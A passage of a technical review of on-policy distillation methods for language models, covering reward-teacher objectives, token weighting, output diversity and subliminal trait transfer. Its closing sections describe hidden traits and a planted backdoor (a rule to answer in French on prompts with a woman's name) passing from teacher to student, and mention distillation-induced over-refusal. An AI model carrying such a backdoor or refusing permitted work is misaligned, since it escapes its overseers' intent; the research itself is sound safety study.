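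With extended reasoning turned on (last column), the untrained student already scored 70.4% on AIME 2024, more than any distilled student scored without it. Much of the improvement in the other columns may therefore come from the student learning to use abilities it already had. With extended reasoning, ROPD added 5 points.

Gains were also small outside mathematics, at 0.8 points on graduate-level science questions and 1.6 on a medical benchmark. A weaker student, Gemma3-4B, improved only from 6.7% to 10.0% on AIME 2024, the equivalent of one more problem out of 30.

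A badly made rubric can give worse results than no rubric. Rubrics based on the problem alone gave an AIME 2024 score of 60.8%, and adding the student's responses raised it to 62.3%, still slightly below the plain judge's score. When the teacher wrote the rubric from the student's responses and only one teacher answer, the score fell to 47.1%. Hong and colleagues attribute this to criteria that follow the steps of a single solution and so penalise other valid ones. A developer who has only one teacher answer per problem should probably use an overall score rather than a rubric.

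### Graded rewards for rankings

Scores for whole outputs also suit reranking, the task of putting search results in order. Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO*, distilled a 4-billion-parameter reranker into a 1-billion-parameter student. The student samples eight rankings from a Plackett–Luce distribution, and GRPO rewards each one according to how well its top six places match the teacher's relevance scores. Those scores come from the teacher's logit for the token "Yes" on each document, so the teacher is not a black box here.

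On 11 unfamiliar search tasks, where a perfect ranking scores 1, the student scored 0.767 with graded rewards, 0.739 when trained to match the teacher's distribution on the student's own rankings, and 0.737 with hard labels. The order was the same across the full benchmark of 126 tasks, with scores of 0.681, 0.666 and 0.648. Hard labels did best on queries similar to the training data, so graded rewards seem to help mainly with unfamiliar material. Prabhakar and colleagues ran most of these variants with a single random seed.

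The student also beat its teacher, which scored 0.688 on the 11 tasks. Most of that gap comes from a few tasks on which the teacher did very poorly. On the worst of these, a search of scientific literature, the teacher scored 0.125, the untrained student 0.982 and the trained student 0.995. The student therefore had most of this ability before distillation.

Rankings are also an easy case for a sequence-level reward. Half of the lists in the data have at most three documents, and so at most six possible orders, which makes it fairly clear which choices led to the score for the whole ranking. This is much harder to tell for a mathematical answer with thousands of tokens.

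## Combining response scores with token-level guidance

A response score shows whether an answer succeeded, but not which of its tokens to change. A teacher's next-token probabilities suggest a change at every position, but the teacher may favour a wrong step or give a low probability to a correct one. Many recent methods therefore use both signals, with the score usually coming from a verifier, a program that checks the final answer.

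A teacher can also help where scores provide no signal, such as when every response in a GRPO group is wrong. *DiffGate* (2026) uses the verifier to pick out failed responses and the teacher to correct individual tokens within them.

### A reward plus a weighted teacher term

The simplest combination is a single objective for the student to maximise:

Objective = average response reward − λ · Σₜ (KL between student and teacher at position t)

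The KL divergence can be computed in either direction, and λ sets the teacher's influence. Wei and colleagues' hybrid also weighted two losses, but both came from the teacher.

In the running example, the student's probabilities are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the teacher's are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Suppose the student writes the first token, λ is 1 and the teacher term is forward KL. The two terms change the logits in proportion to:

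| Response | Reward term | Teacher term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (advantage −1) | −0.2, +0.1, +0.1 | −0.2, +0.2, 0 | −0.4, +0.3, +0.1 |
| Correct (advantage +1) | +0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.2, +0.2, 0 | 0, +0.1, −0.1 |

After a wrong response, the reward term lowers the first token and raises the other two equally, while the teacher term also indicates that the second is the better alternative. After a correct response, the teacher term cancels all the credit that the reward term gives the first token.

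This conflict gets worse as the student improves. Once all the responses in a group are correct, their advantages are zero, so only the teacher term still changes the student, and it moves the student away from choices that worked. *KDRL* (2025), an early method of this kind, got better results when the teacher term had a moderate weight, or one that fell during training. Dropping the teacher term for correct responses gave about the same performance with shorter responses. *ToolOPD* (2026), which trains models to use tools, keeps the weight small so that the teacher term does not override the reward.

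A fixed weight λ on the teacher term also limits how good the student can become. If that term is the reverse KL over whole responses, the best student's probability of a response y is proportional to p(y) · exp(r(y)/λ), where p(y) is the teacher's probability and r(y) is the reward. This follows from the same argument that gives DPO's solution. Suppose the teacher solves a problem 60% of the time and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, while an incorrect one earns 0. The best student then solves it 80% of the time with λ = 1 and 99% of the time with λ = 0.25. A smaller weight raises the limit but gives a weak student less help.

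### Reducing the teacher's influence as the student improves

In *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (September 2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues measured how a helpful teacher can become harmful. Their student models transcribe page images containing deliberate misspellings, which vision-language models tend to correct. The reward combines similarity to the true text with the share of misspelled words the student reproduces exactly. The teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the student's starting model that receives the true text in its prompt instead of the image.

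They first trained a student on rewards alone, then had the teacher score the student's transcriptions of 1,000 synthetic pages. As the student's recall of misspelled words rose from 7% to 98%, the ratio of helpful to harmful teacher signals on those words fell from 12.6 to 0.11. A signal is harmful if it favours a wrong token or disfavours a correct one. Where the student had written a correct token, the teacher's top choice was wrong 9.5% of the time at step 100 and 42.9% at step 300.

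Their method, GAD-RL (unrelated to the adversarial GAD), adjusts the teacher term in three ways:

- A gate turns the term off for a group if any of its responses earns a reward of at least 0.95.
- Attenuation shrinks the term as the group's average reward rises. At an average of 0.9, only 1.8% of the original weight remains.
- A token weight multiplies the forward KL at each position by the student's probability for the teacher's top choice, so the student makes only small updates towards tokens it finds very unlikely.

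The table shows recall of misspelled words on CHAOS-Bench, which has 500 realistic pages from academic papers:

| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| Reward alone (GRPO) | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| Reward plus teacher, fixed weight | 55.5% | 41.7% |
| GAD-RL | 59.9% | 56.4% |

This experiment isolates the value of the combination well because, for each model, all the students start from the same checkpoint and train for 300 steps, and the fixed-weight version uses the same token-level loss as GAD-RL. For Qwen3.5-2B, adding the teacher at a fixed weight gained 4.0 points, and adjusting its influence gained another 4.4. For Qwen3-VL-2B, adding the teacher at a fixed weight lost 11 points, and adjusting its influence turned that loss into a 4-point gain.

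The best fixed weight is hard to find. Of the four that Wang and colleagues tried on Qwen3.5-2B, only λ = 0.005 beat reward alone, scoring 55.5% against 51.5%. Five times that weight gave 48.7%, and half of it gave 50.1%. One would expect half the weight to score between reward alone and λ = 0.005, so scores may vary by a few points from run to run. GAD-RL was less sensitive to the weight and still reached 58.8% with ten times as much.

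Attenuation accounts for most of the benefit of adjusting the teacher. Removing attenuation lowered recall to 54.1%, while removing the gate lowered it only to 59.3%. Simpler rules also helped. Recall was 56.9% when the weight decreased steadily over training, and 57.8% when the teacher term applied only to responses with rewards below 0.5.

Other methods check whether the teacher and the verifier agree. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a correct response only if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and a wrong one only if the teacher assigns it a lower probability. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) applies a similar test to each token, keeping positive log-ratios in correct responses and negative ones in wrong responses. In the running example, the first token's score of −0.29 would count only in a wrong response, and the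 second token's +1.10 only in a correct one.

*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* also proves that an idealised version of this update raises accuracy and, if the step is small enough, does not increase the student's divergence from the teacher. The proof assumes that the teacher's preferences follow how much each token improves the student's chance of success, which may not hold even for a teacher with high overall accuracy.

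*Verify Before You Distill* (2026) has the teacher answer each prompt several times and uses its pass rate to decide whether the student trains on the teacher's guidance. The teacher's confidence would be a poor substitute for the pass rate, because a model can be equally confident in right and wrong answers.

### Distillation first, reinforcement second

A developer can also avoid the conflict by using the two signals one after the other. Ye, Gu and colleagues did this in *OPDSearch+* (August 2026) with a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The student was Qwen2.5-3B, a base model without instruction training, and the teacher was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with no extra training for the task. The student first ran its own searches and learned from the teacher's token probabilities. It then trained with GRPO, without the teacher. An exactly matching answer earned 90% of the reward,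 and correct formatting earned the other 10%.

| Training | Average exact match on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Reward alone | 35.2% |
| Distillation alone | 36.6% |
| Distillation and reward together | 36.6% |
| Supervised training on correct teacher responses, then reward | 41.9% |
| Distillation from a 7B teacher, then reward | 42.1% |
| Distillation from the 14B teacher, then reward | 44.0% |
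| 14B teacher | 39.9% |

The two-stage student beat both its teacher and the students that learned from only one signal. Nearly all of its advantage over the reward-only student came from questions that require several facts. On single-fact questions, it scored 52.0% and the reward-only student scored 51.4%. Almost half of the 8.8-point average gain came from Bamboogle, a benchmark with only 125 questions.

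The teacher seems to help mainly by preparing the student for reinforcement learning. The 7B teacher scored only 30.8%, below the student trained on reward alone, yet distilling from it before reinforcement learning raised the final score by almost 7 points. Supervised training on the 14B teacher's text helped about as much. On-policy distillation from the same teacher added 2.2 points to that, so any reasonable introduction to the task would probably have produced most of the gain.

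Ye and colleagues attribute the weak result of joint training to interference between the two objectives. However, they tried only one weight for the teacher term, 1.0, and the student scored almost the same as one trained by distillation alone, which suggests that the teacher term dominated. The experiment therefore does not show that training on the two signals one after the other is better than a well-tuned mixture. The two-stage student also had one more training phase than the single-signal students, so they differ in more than the order of the signals.

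### Extrapolating beyond the teacher

ExOPD, the variant of token-level distillation in Hong and colleagues' comparison, tries to take a student past its teacher without checking any answers during distillation. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, derived it from the whole-response reward behind MiniLLM, ln p(y) − ln q(y). Adding and subtracting the log-probability under a reference model gives:

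ln(p(y)/ref(y)) − ln(q(y)/ref(y))

The first part acts as a reward for moving in the direction that separates the teacher from the reference, and the average of the second is a KL penalty for leaving the reference. Ordinary distillation weights them equally. ExOPD multiplies the reward by a factor k greater than 1, so the best student has probabilities proportional to:

ref(y) · (p(y)/ref(y))^k

AlignDistil's target has the same form, with a DPO model in place of the teacher. In practice, ExOPD uses a token-level version in which each sampled token's score is ln(p/q) + (k − 1) · ln(p/ref). If the student's starting probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) serve as the reference, the target in the running example is:

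| k | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the teacher) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

Correctness affects the teacher's guidance only through the teacher's training. In the main experiments, the teachers were copies of the student that had been trained with GRPO on correct answers, so their log-ratios reflect what reinforcement learning changed. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the same log-ratio to describe teacher guidance and verifier scores as two kinds of reward.

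With a Qwen3-4B student, ExOPD with k = 1.25 averaged 48.0% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.5% for ordinary on-policy distillation and 46.0% for the teacher. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's average to only 46.9%. On three coding benchmarks, ExOPD scored 62.1%, the teacher 61.2% and ordinary distillation 60.8%.

Only k differs between the two distillation methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of extrapolation but doesn't test adding a response score. The gains are small, and Yang and colleagues chose k = 1.25 after comparing several values on the same benchmarks. Raising k to 1.5 could make training unstable, because it pushes the student toward tokens with unusually large log-ratios.

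Small students trained with extrapolation still scored below a much larger teacher. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7%, ExOPD raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score from 42.6% to 45.3% and a 1.7-billion-parameter student's from 23.1% to 25.4%. In a separate test, results were better when the reference model was the version of the teacher from before reinforcement learning, but developers often do not have that model.

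ExOPD can also hurt performance. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a teacher from the MiMo family, a Qwen3 student averaged 44.4% on mathematics under ExOPD and 50.7% under ordinary distillation. With two Qwen3 teachers, ExOPD helped the same student.

### Weighting tokens by difficulty or uncertainty

Guidance can also vary from token to token within a response. Two methods from 2026 do this on fixed training answers, without a response score.

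AdaKD, from Xie, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Token-Adaptive Knowledge Distillation*, treats a token as difficult if the student and teacher disagree about it. It measures their disagreement by the Hellinger distance:

Distance = √(½ · Σ (√p(v) − √q(v))²)

The distance is 0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions with no overlap and 0.18 in the running example. AdaKD trains only on the most difficult tokens and adjusts their share as the loss changes. It also lowers the softmax temperature for difficult tokens, which sharpens the target, and raises it for easy ones.

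In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 student, reverse KL alone gave an average Rouge-L score of 37.0. Selecting tokens raised it to only 37.1, adjusting their temperatures raised it to 38.6, and doing both gave 39.0. Giving difficult tokens the higher temperature instead of the lower one reduced the score to 35.7. Token selection with a uniform low temperature of about 0.6 scored 38.2, so more than half of the temperature gain did not depend on varying the temperature between tokens.

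*EGAD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the teacher's uncertainty, measured by entropy, −Σ p(v) · ln p(v), which is 0 when the teacher is certain and 0.90 in the running example. It gives more weight to low-entropy tokens in the first half of training and to high-entropy tokens in the second. It also raises the temperature as entropy increases, and it trains the student to match some of the teacher's internal activations on the two-thirds of tokens where the teacher is most uncertain.

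The weights vary less than this description suggests. A token the teacher is certain about has a weight of 0.73 in the first half and 0.50 in the second, while the weight of the example token rises from 0.53 to 0.71. The temperature formula has a nominal range of 1 to 5, but it gives even a completely certain token a temperature of 3. In tests with a 2.7-billion-parameter OPT student, the full method averaged 26.4 on Rouge-L. Removing the weighting schedule lowered this average by 1.0 point, removing the temperature rule by 0.6 and removing the activation matching by 0.4.

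AdaKD gives difficult tokens a low temperature and EGAD gives them a high one, but the two methods define difficulty differently. If the teacher is certain and the student is wrong, the token is difficult for AdaKD and easy for EGAD, so both methods use a relatively low temperature.

### Keeping only signals that agree with the student's own learning

A large disagreement between the student and the teacher may be about style. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, from November 2026, the average magnitude of the teacher–student log-ratio was 3.5 times as high on wording and formatting tokens as on mathematical ones. Ordinary sampled-token distillation therefore makes its largest corrections to the student's style.

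The method proposed there, SD-OPD, also compares the student with its base model from before instruction training. At each token it computes two log-ratios, student to base and teacher to student, and subtracts from each its average at that prefix. If the two results have the same sign, the student–base value sets the size of the update; otherwise the token has no effect. The teacher therefore influences the direction of learning but not its strength.

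Suppose the base model's probabilities in the running example were (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Training has since raised the student's probability for the first token and lowered it for the second, while matching the teacher would require the opposite changes. The signs disagree for all three tokens, so the student gets no update at this prefix, even though the teacher gives the second token three times the probability that the student does. SD-OPD can reinforce changes that the student has already begun to make, but it discards corrections that would reverse them.

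It nevertheless beat ordinary distillation by 7.8 to 10.4 points on average across six mathematics benchmarks, in five pairings of teacher and student. One 8-billion-parameter student scored 76.1%, above its 30-billion-parameter teacher's 73.8%. These are the ablations with a 1.7-billion-parameter student:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before distillation | 25.0% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 42.9% |
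| SD-OPD | 52.6% |
| SD-OPD, with the student–base comparison fixed at the starting student | 34.5% |
| SD-OPD without the teacher | 0% |

Without the teacher, the student's responses shrank to between 5 and 13 tokens, so the teacher's veto is essential. Updating the comparison while the student learns is also essential. The ablations don't show which part of SD-OPD makes it better than ordinary distillation, because it changes what determines the update's strength, filters tokens by sign, subtracts averages and limits large updates more strictly. A run with the same filter and the teacher's own log-ratios would have separated some of these effects.

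As with ROPD, some of SD-OPD's gain may come from abilities the student already had. In tests with extended reasoning turned off, training raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student's AIME 2024 score from 13.1% to 45.4%. *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 45.6% for a Qwen3 model of the same size with extended reasoning on, before any distillation.

### A different teacher for each token

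Like Yu and colleagues, Luo and colleagues studied self-distillation with a worked solution in the teacher's prompt. In October 2026 they proposed using seven versions of this teacher. One version's prompt contains the whole solution, and the others contain half or three-quarters of it, taken from the beginning, the end or a random place. All seven prompts include the final answer.

One experiment tested which version helps where by having a teacher take over from the student for 64 to 256 tokens in the middle of a response, then letting the student finish. The version that raised accuracy most at one position also did so at another position in the same response only about half the time. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, with only four completions per problem in each setting, chance often determined which version looked best.

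MTA-OPSD chooses a teacher for each token in two steps. It first groups the teachers by whether they give the student's token a higher or lower probability than the student does. From the larger group, it then uses the teacher with the largest KL divergence from the student. *MOPD-Router* (2026), which combines separate expert teachers, tests other measures for each token, including a teacher's entropy and how far that teacher has moved from its own base model.

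The ablations used Qwen3-1.7B and averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks:

| Teacher at each token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 51.1% |
| Whole solution | 54.0% |
| First three-quarters of the solution | 56.2% |
| Random choice among the seven | 53.6% |
| Average of all seven losses | 53.7% |
| Largest KL, without voting | 52.9% |
| Majority vote, then random choice | 56.6% |
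| Majority vote, then largest KL | 57.0% |

These comparisons use the same model and training data, so they separate the benefit of choosing a teacher from the benefit of having seven. Voting accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Picking the teacher with the largest KL from the majority adds only 0.4 points over picking one at random from that group. The full method scores 0.8 points higher than always showing the teacher the first three-quarters of the solution. That lead is small given that Luo and colleagues took the scores from each run's best checkpoint on the test problems, and a single teacher needs far less computation.

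## Effects on diversity and unintended traits

A student that matches its teacher's accuracy may still be less varied than the teacher, solving every problem by the same method. It may also pick up a habit from the teacher that is unrelated to the task.

### Entropy as a measure of variety

EGAD uses entropy to measure a teacher's uncertainty, and entropy also measures how varied a model's outputs are. An even choice among N tokens has an entropy of ln N, so in the running example, the teacher's entropy of 0.90 is equivalent to an even choice among about 2.5 tokens, and the student's 0.64 to an even choice among about 1.9.

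In October 2026, Zucchet and Linderman worked out how distillation changes a student's average entropy. Once training with forward KL has converged, the averages over the training text satisfy:

Student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL

The proof uses the fact that multiplying all the weights of the student's last layer by the same factor sharpens or flattens every prediction at once. At an optimum, no small change of this kind can reduce the loss, which implies that the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the KL divergence between them. This divergence is positive when the student cannot fully match its teacher, so the student's predictions are then more varied on average than the teacher's.

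Suppose a student cannot tell two equally common prefixes apart. After one, the teacher picks A or B with equal probability, and after the other, A or C. Minimizing forward KL trains the student to give A a probability of 50% and B and C 25% each. The student's entropy is then 1.04 nats, which is the teacher's 0.69 plus a remaining KL of 0.35. Minimizing reverse KL trains the student to put all its probability on A, the only token the teacher picks after both prefixes, so its entropy is 0.

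Reverse KL does not always lower entropy, because its formula also contains a term that rewards the student for variety. In a toy model with a 64-token vocabulary, that term dominated when the student had too many prefixes to learn or when the teacher's distributions were very flat. Zucchet and Linderman did not see this on average in real language models.

They checked the forward-KL equation on OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of open models. Ordinary pre-training is a form of forward-KL training in which the source of the text is the teacher. The models' entropy closely matched their training loss at every size. They then distilled three Qwen3 teachers into a 600-million-parameter student on mathematics problems, testing each divergence on the student's text and on the teacher's. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every combination. Training on the student's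 own text gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but this effect was two to three times smaller than the effect of the choice of divergence.

On-policy distillation therefore lowers entropy because developers usually pair it with token-level reverse KL, not because the student generates the training text. Each combination was run only once, but the pattern held for all three teachers.

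### Where the teacher is uncertain

Average entropy does not show where in a response a model is uncertain. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (October 2026), Yang, Tang and colleagues measured the student's and teacher's entropy at each position of the student's responses and calculated the correlation between the two. The correlation rose along with accuracy when distillation worked, but started high and soon levelled off when it failed. The difference between the student's and teacher's average entropy did not distinguish the two cases.

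The student's gains do not seem to depend on the teacher answering the training problems correctly. A teacher with extra reinforcement learning raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's average on six mathematics competitions by 6.1 points using only problems the teacher had got wrong, and by 4.4 points using problems it had got right. A larger teacher trained with the same recipe as the student gave almost no gain with either set of problems.

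Yang and colleagues tested whether the location of the uncertainty causes the improvement by building an artificial teacher from a copy of the original student. At each position, they set the softmax temperature so that the copy's entropy matched the successful teacher's. Changing the temperature doesn't change how tokens rank by probability, so the artificial teacher kept the student's ranking and differed only in its uncertainty. It improved the student by 2.2 points after 100 steps, compared with 4.8 for the real teacher.

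The experiment had no control that used one temperature for all positions, so part of the 2.2 points could come from generally sharper predictions. It also tested only sampled-token distillation on mathematics, with students of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

### Self-distillation and lost alternatives

A student's outputs lose diversity more easily when its teacher is the same model with extra information in the prompt. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, June 2026) studies the case where that information is a correct solution. The student writes several responses, a program checks them, and the teacher scores the student's text with one of the correct responses in its prompt as a demonstration.

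Their sequence-level derivation minimises the average reverse KL to this teacher over possible demonstrations d, plus β times the KL from the base model. The best student has probabilities proportional to:

base(y) · exp( average over d of ln(base(y given d)/base(y)) / (1 + β) )

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty scales each response's original probability by an exponential function of its reward. Two correct responses earn the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. In self-distillation, a response's probability rises more if the demonstrations make that response more likely, and most demonstrations use the most common solutions.

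For example, suppose methods A and B both solve a problem correctly, but a model uses A three times as often as B. Suppose also that a demonstration of either method doubles that method's odds against the other, and that three-quarters of the demonstrations use A. With β = 0, the ratio of A to B rises from 3 to 4.2. Repeating the process with the new model as teacher raises it to 6.5.

The token-level derivation applies the same argument to the next token v at a fixed prefix, and gives the same formula with v in place of y. Developers use this version in practice. Nicolicioiu and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that it could narrow outputs further, because a token that begins an unusual solution may have nothing obvious in common with the demonstration at that point. Both derivations also assume a fixed teacher, while the teacher in their experiments changed slowly to track the student.

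They compared self-distillation with GRPO on multiple-choice science questions, using three random seeds:

| Model and training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

The self-distilled models were more accurate on a single attempt but gained much less from further attempts. However, pass@16 is a weak measure of useful variety here, because with four options per question, random guessing would pick the right answer at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time.

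Better evidence comes from a task in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model had to find a route through a graph. Each possible route passed through one category of words, such as birds or fruit. The self-distilled model used the fewest categories, and it failed on test graphs where the researchers had blocked some of the routes. Giving the teacher varied demonstrations from another model did not help.

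On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models. Measuring entropy would not have revealed the problem there, because a model can vary its wording and still reach the same answer each time.

Zucchet and Linderman found that the choice of divergence can make self-distillation much worse. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on chemistry questions, its entropy collapsed with reverse KL, and also when the teacher was always the latest version of the student. A Jensen–Shannon divergence with a slowly updated teacher avoided both failures.

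### Traits that pass through sampled text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes their procedure. A model given an instruction such as "You love cats" answers unrelated prompts, and a filter removes any references to cats. A fresh copy of the same model is then trained on the remaining text and may start to name cats as its favourite animal. The effect was strongest with number sequences. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B.

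In experiments, traits did not transfer between models with different origins, such as from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. The proposed theoretical explanation is that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a training step on the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved.

Later work looked for the tokens that carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues on "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. They found that training on these tokens alone preserved the transfer, while leaving them out weakened it. In the paper's own measurements, five tokens per response from an owl-loving teacher accounted for 67% of the total difference in log-probability between owl-loving and neutral prompts.

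In some models, number frequencies alone are enough to transfer much of a teacher's bias. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's sequences, then made artificial sequences by drawing every number independently from those frequencies. Training on these sequences preserved 40–92% of the transfer in 160-million-parameter Pythia models, but only 5–36% in 1-billion-parameter OLMo models. In earlier tests on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers across responses had removed most of the transfer.

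The October 2026 Pythia study also found far weaker transfer between models with different origins. When student and teacher shared a base model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student did. Among them, the animal's probability rose by a median of 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both initial weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

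The student does not always acquire exactly the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher told to love emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75% of their 900 comparisons, another trait increased more than the teacher's.

### Traits that pass through token probabilities

When the student learns from full next-token distributions, the training signal can carry a trait that is absent from the training text. For example, a teacher with a preference for bears gives "bear" some probability at every position, even if the word never appears in the text.

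Tang and colleagues tested this with on-policy distillation. They fine-tuned a teacher on about 8,000 synthetic documents that presented an animal, such as bears, as well loved. They then trained a student on its own continuations of ordinary text, using full-vocabulary reverse KL and discarding continuations that mentioned animals. After about 5,000 continuations, the student's probability for the target animal had risen by a median of 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the animal.

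This transfer depended much less on shared origins. It occurred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and models with the same base had no consistent advantage in the main Pythia comparison. It also occurred with forward KL and when the student trained on existing text instead of its own, so neither reverse KL nor on-policy training was necessary.

Keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens did not remove the trait. Transfer was strongest when the loss used the top 5 to 30 tokens. Excluding 43 animal-name tokens from a top-10 loss sharply reduced transfer, but some remained when the teacher and student shared a base model. Almost none remained with a 160-million-parameter teacher and a 410-million-parameter student.

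The Pythia experiments cannot show whether sampled text or probabilities transfer more, because the two kinds of run used different teachers and data. No study in this group compares the two channels for an unwanted preference under equal conditions. The closest comparison, in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), tests an artificial skill. A 35-billion-parameter teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then wrote unrelated text. Two students with the same settings trained on that text. The predictions of the student that matched the teacher's top 32 probabilities explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, while those of the student that saw only the sampled tokens explained none.

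That was the best result of three random networks, and the shared settings may have suited one student better. Sampled text can transfer some skills. In another test, a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60% after it was trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated instructions.

Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a backdoor, a hidden rule to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on 90,000 number sequences with access to the teacher's probabilities followed the rule on 23.5% of such prompts. A student trained on sampled tokens peaked at 17%, with 50 times as many sequences. The two setups used different teachers, so these results compare data efficiency only roughly.

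### Keeping the skill without the faults

Filtering the training text is not enough to keep out a teacher's faults. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hidden traits can survive even a faithful paraphrase. A developer who uses token probabilities can also remove tokens from the loss, but must know which trait to look for.

When a student trains on sampled text, a teacher with a different base model is less likely to pass on unintended traits. For example, the letter-counting skill did not transfer from Qwen to a Nemotron model. The Pythia results give no reason to expect the same protection when the student trains on full probabilities. Switching from probabilities to text may reduce hidden transfer, but it could also teach the intended skill less well, and these studies did not measure that trade-off.

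Limiting how far the student can move may increase the transfer of unintended traits. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that explicit penalties or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, could cause strong transfer where full fine-tuning typically caused none. However, Tang and colleagues observed transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia.

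Testing the teacher can also give a misleading picture of its students. In the Pythia study, moving the sentences about bears from the end of the teacher's training documents to the start left the teacher's preference about equally strong, but its students acquired much less of it. The student therefore needs its own tests, ideally with a control student whose teacher lacks the suspected trait. The tests should also cover related traits and faults that the teacher never had, such as the over-refusal that whole-response reverse KL can cause.

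Developers need to check variety separately, for example by measuring Pass@k on problems whose answers are hard to guess or by counting distinct solution methods. If variety is falling, they can change the divergence and still train on on-policy text. Making this change early is better because reverse KL barely raises the probability of tokens the student has almost stopped using.
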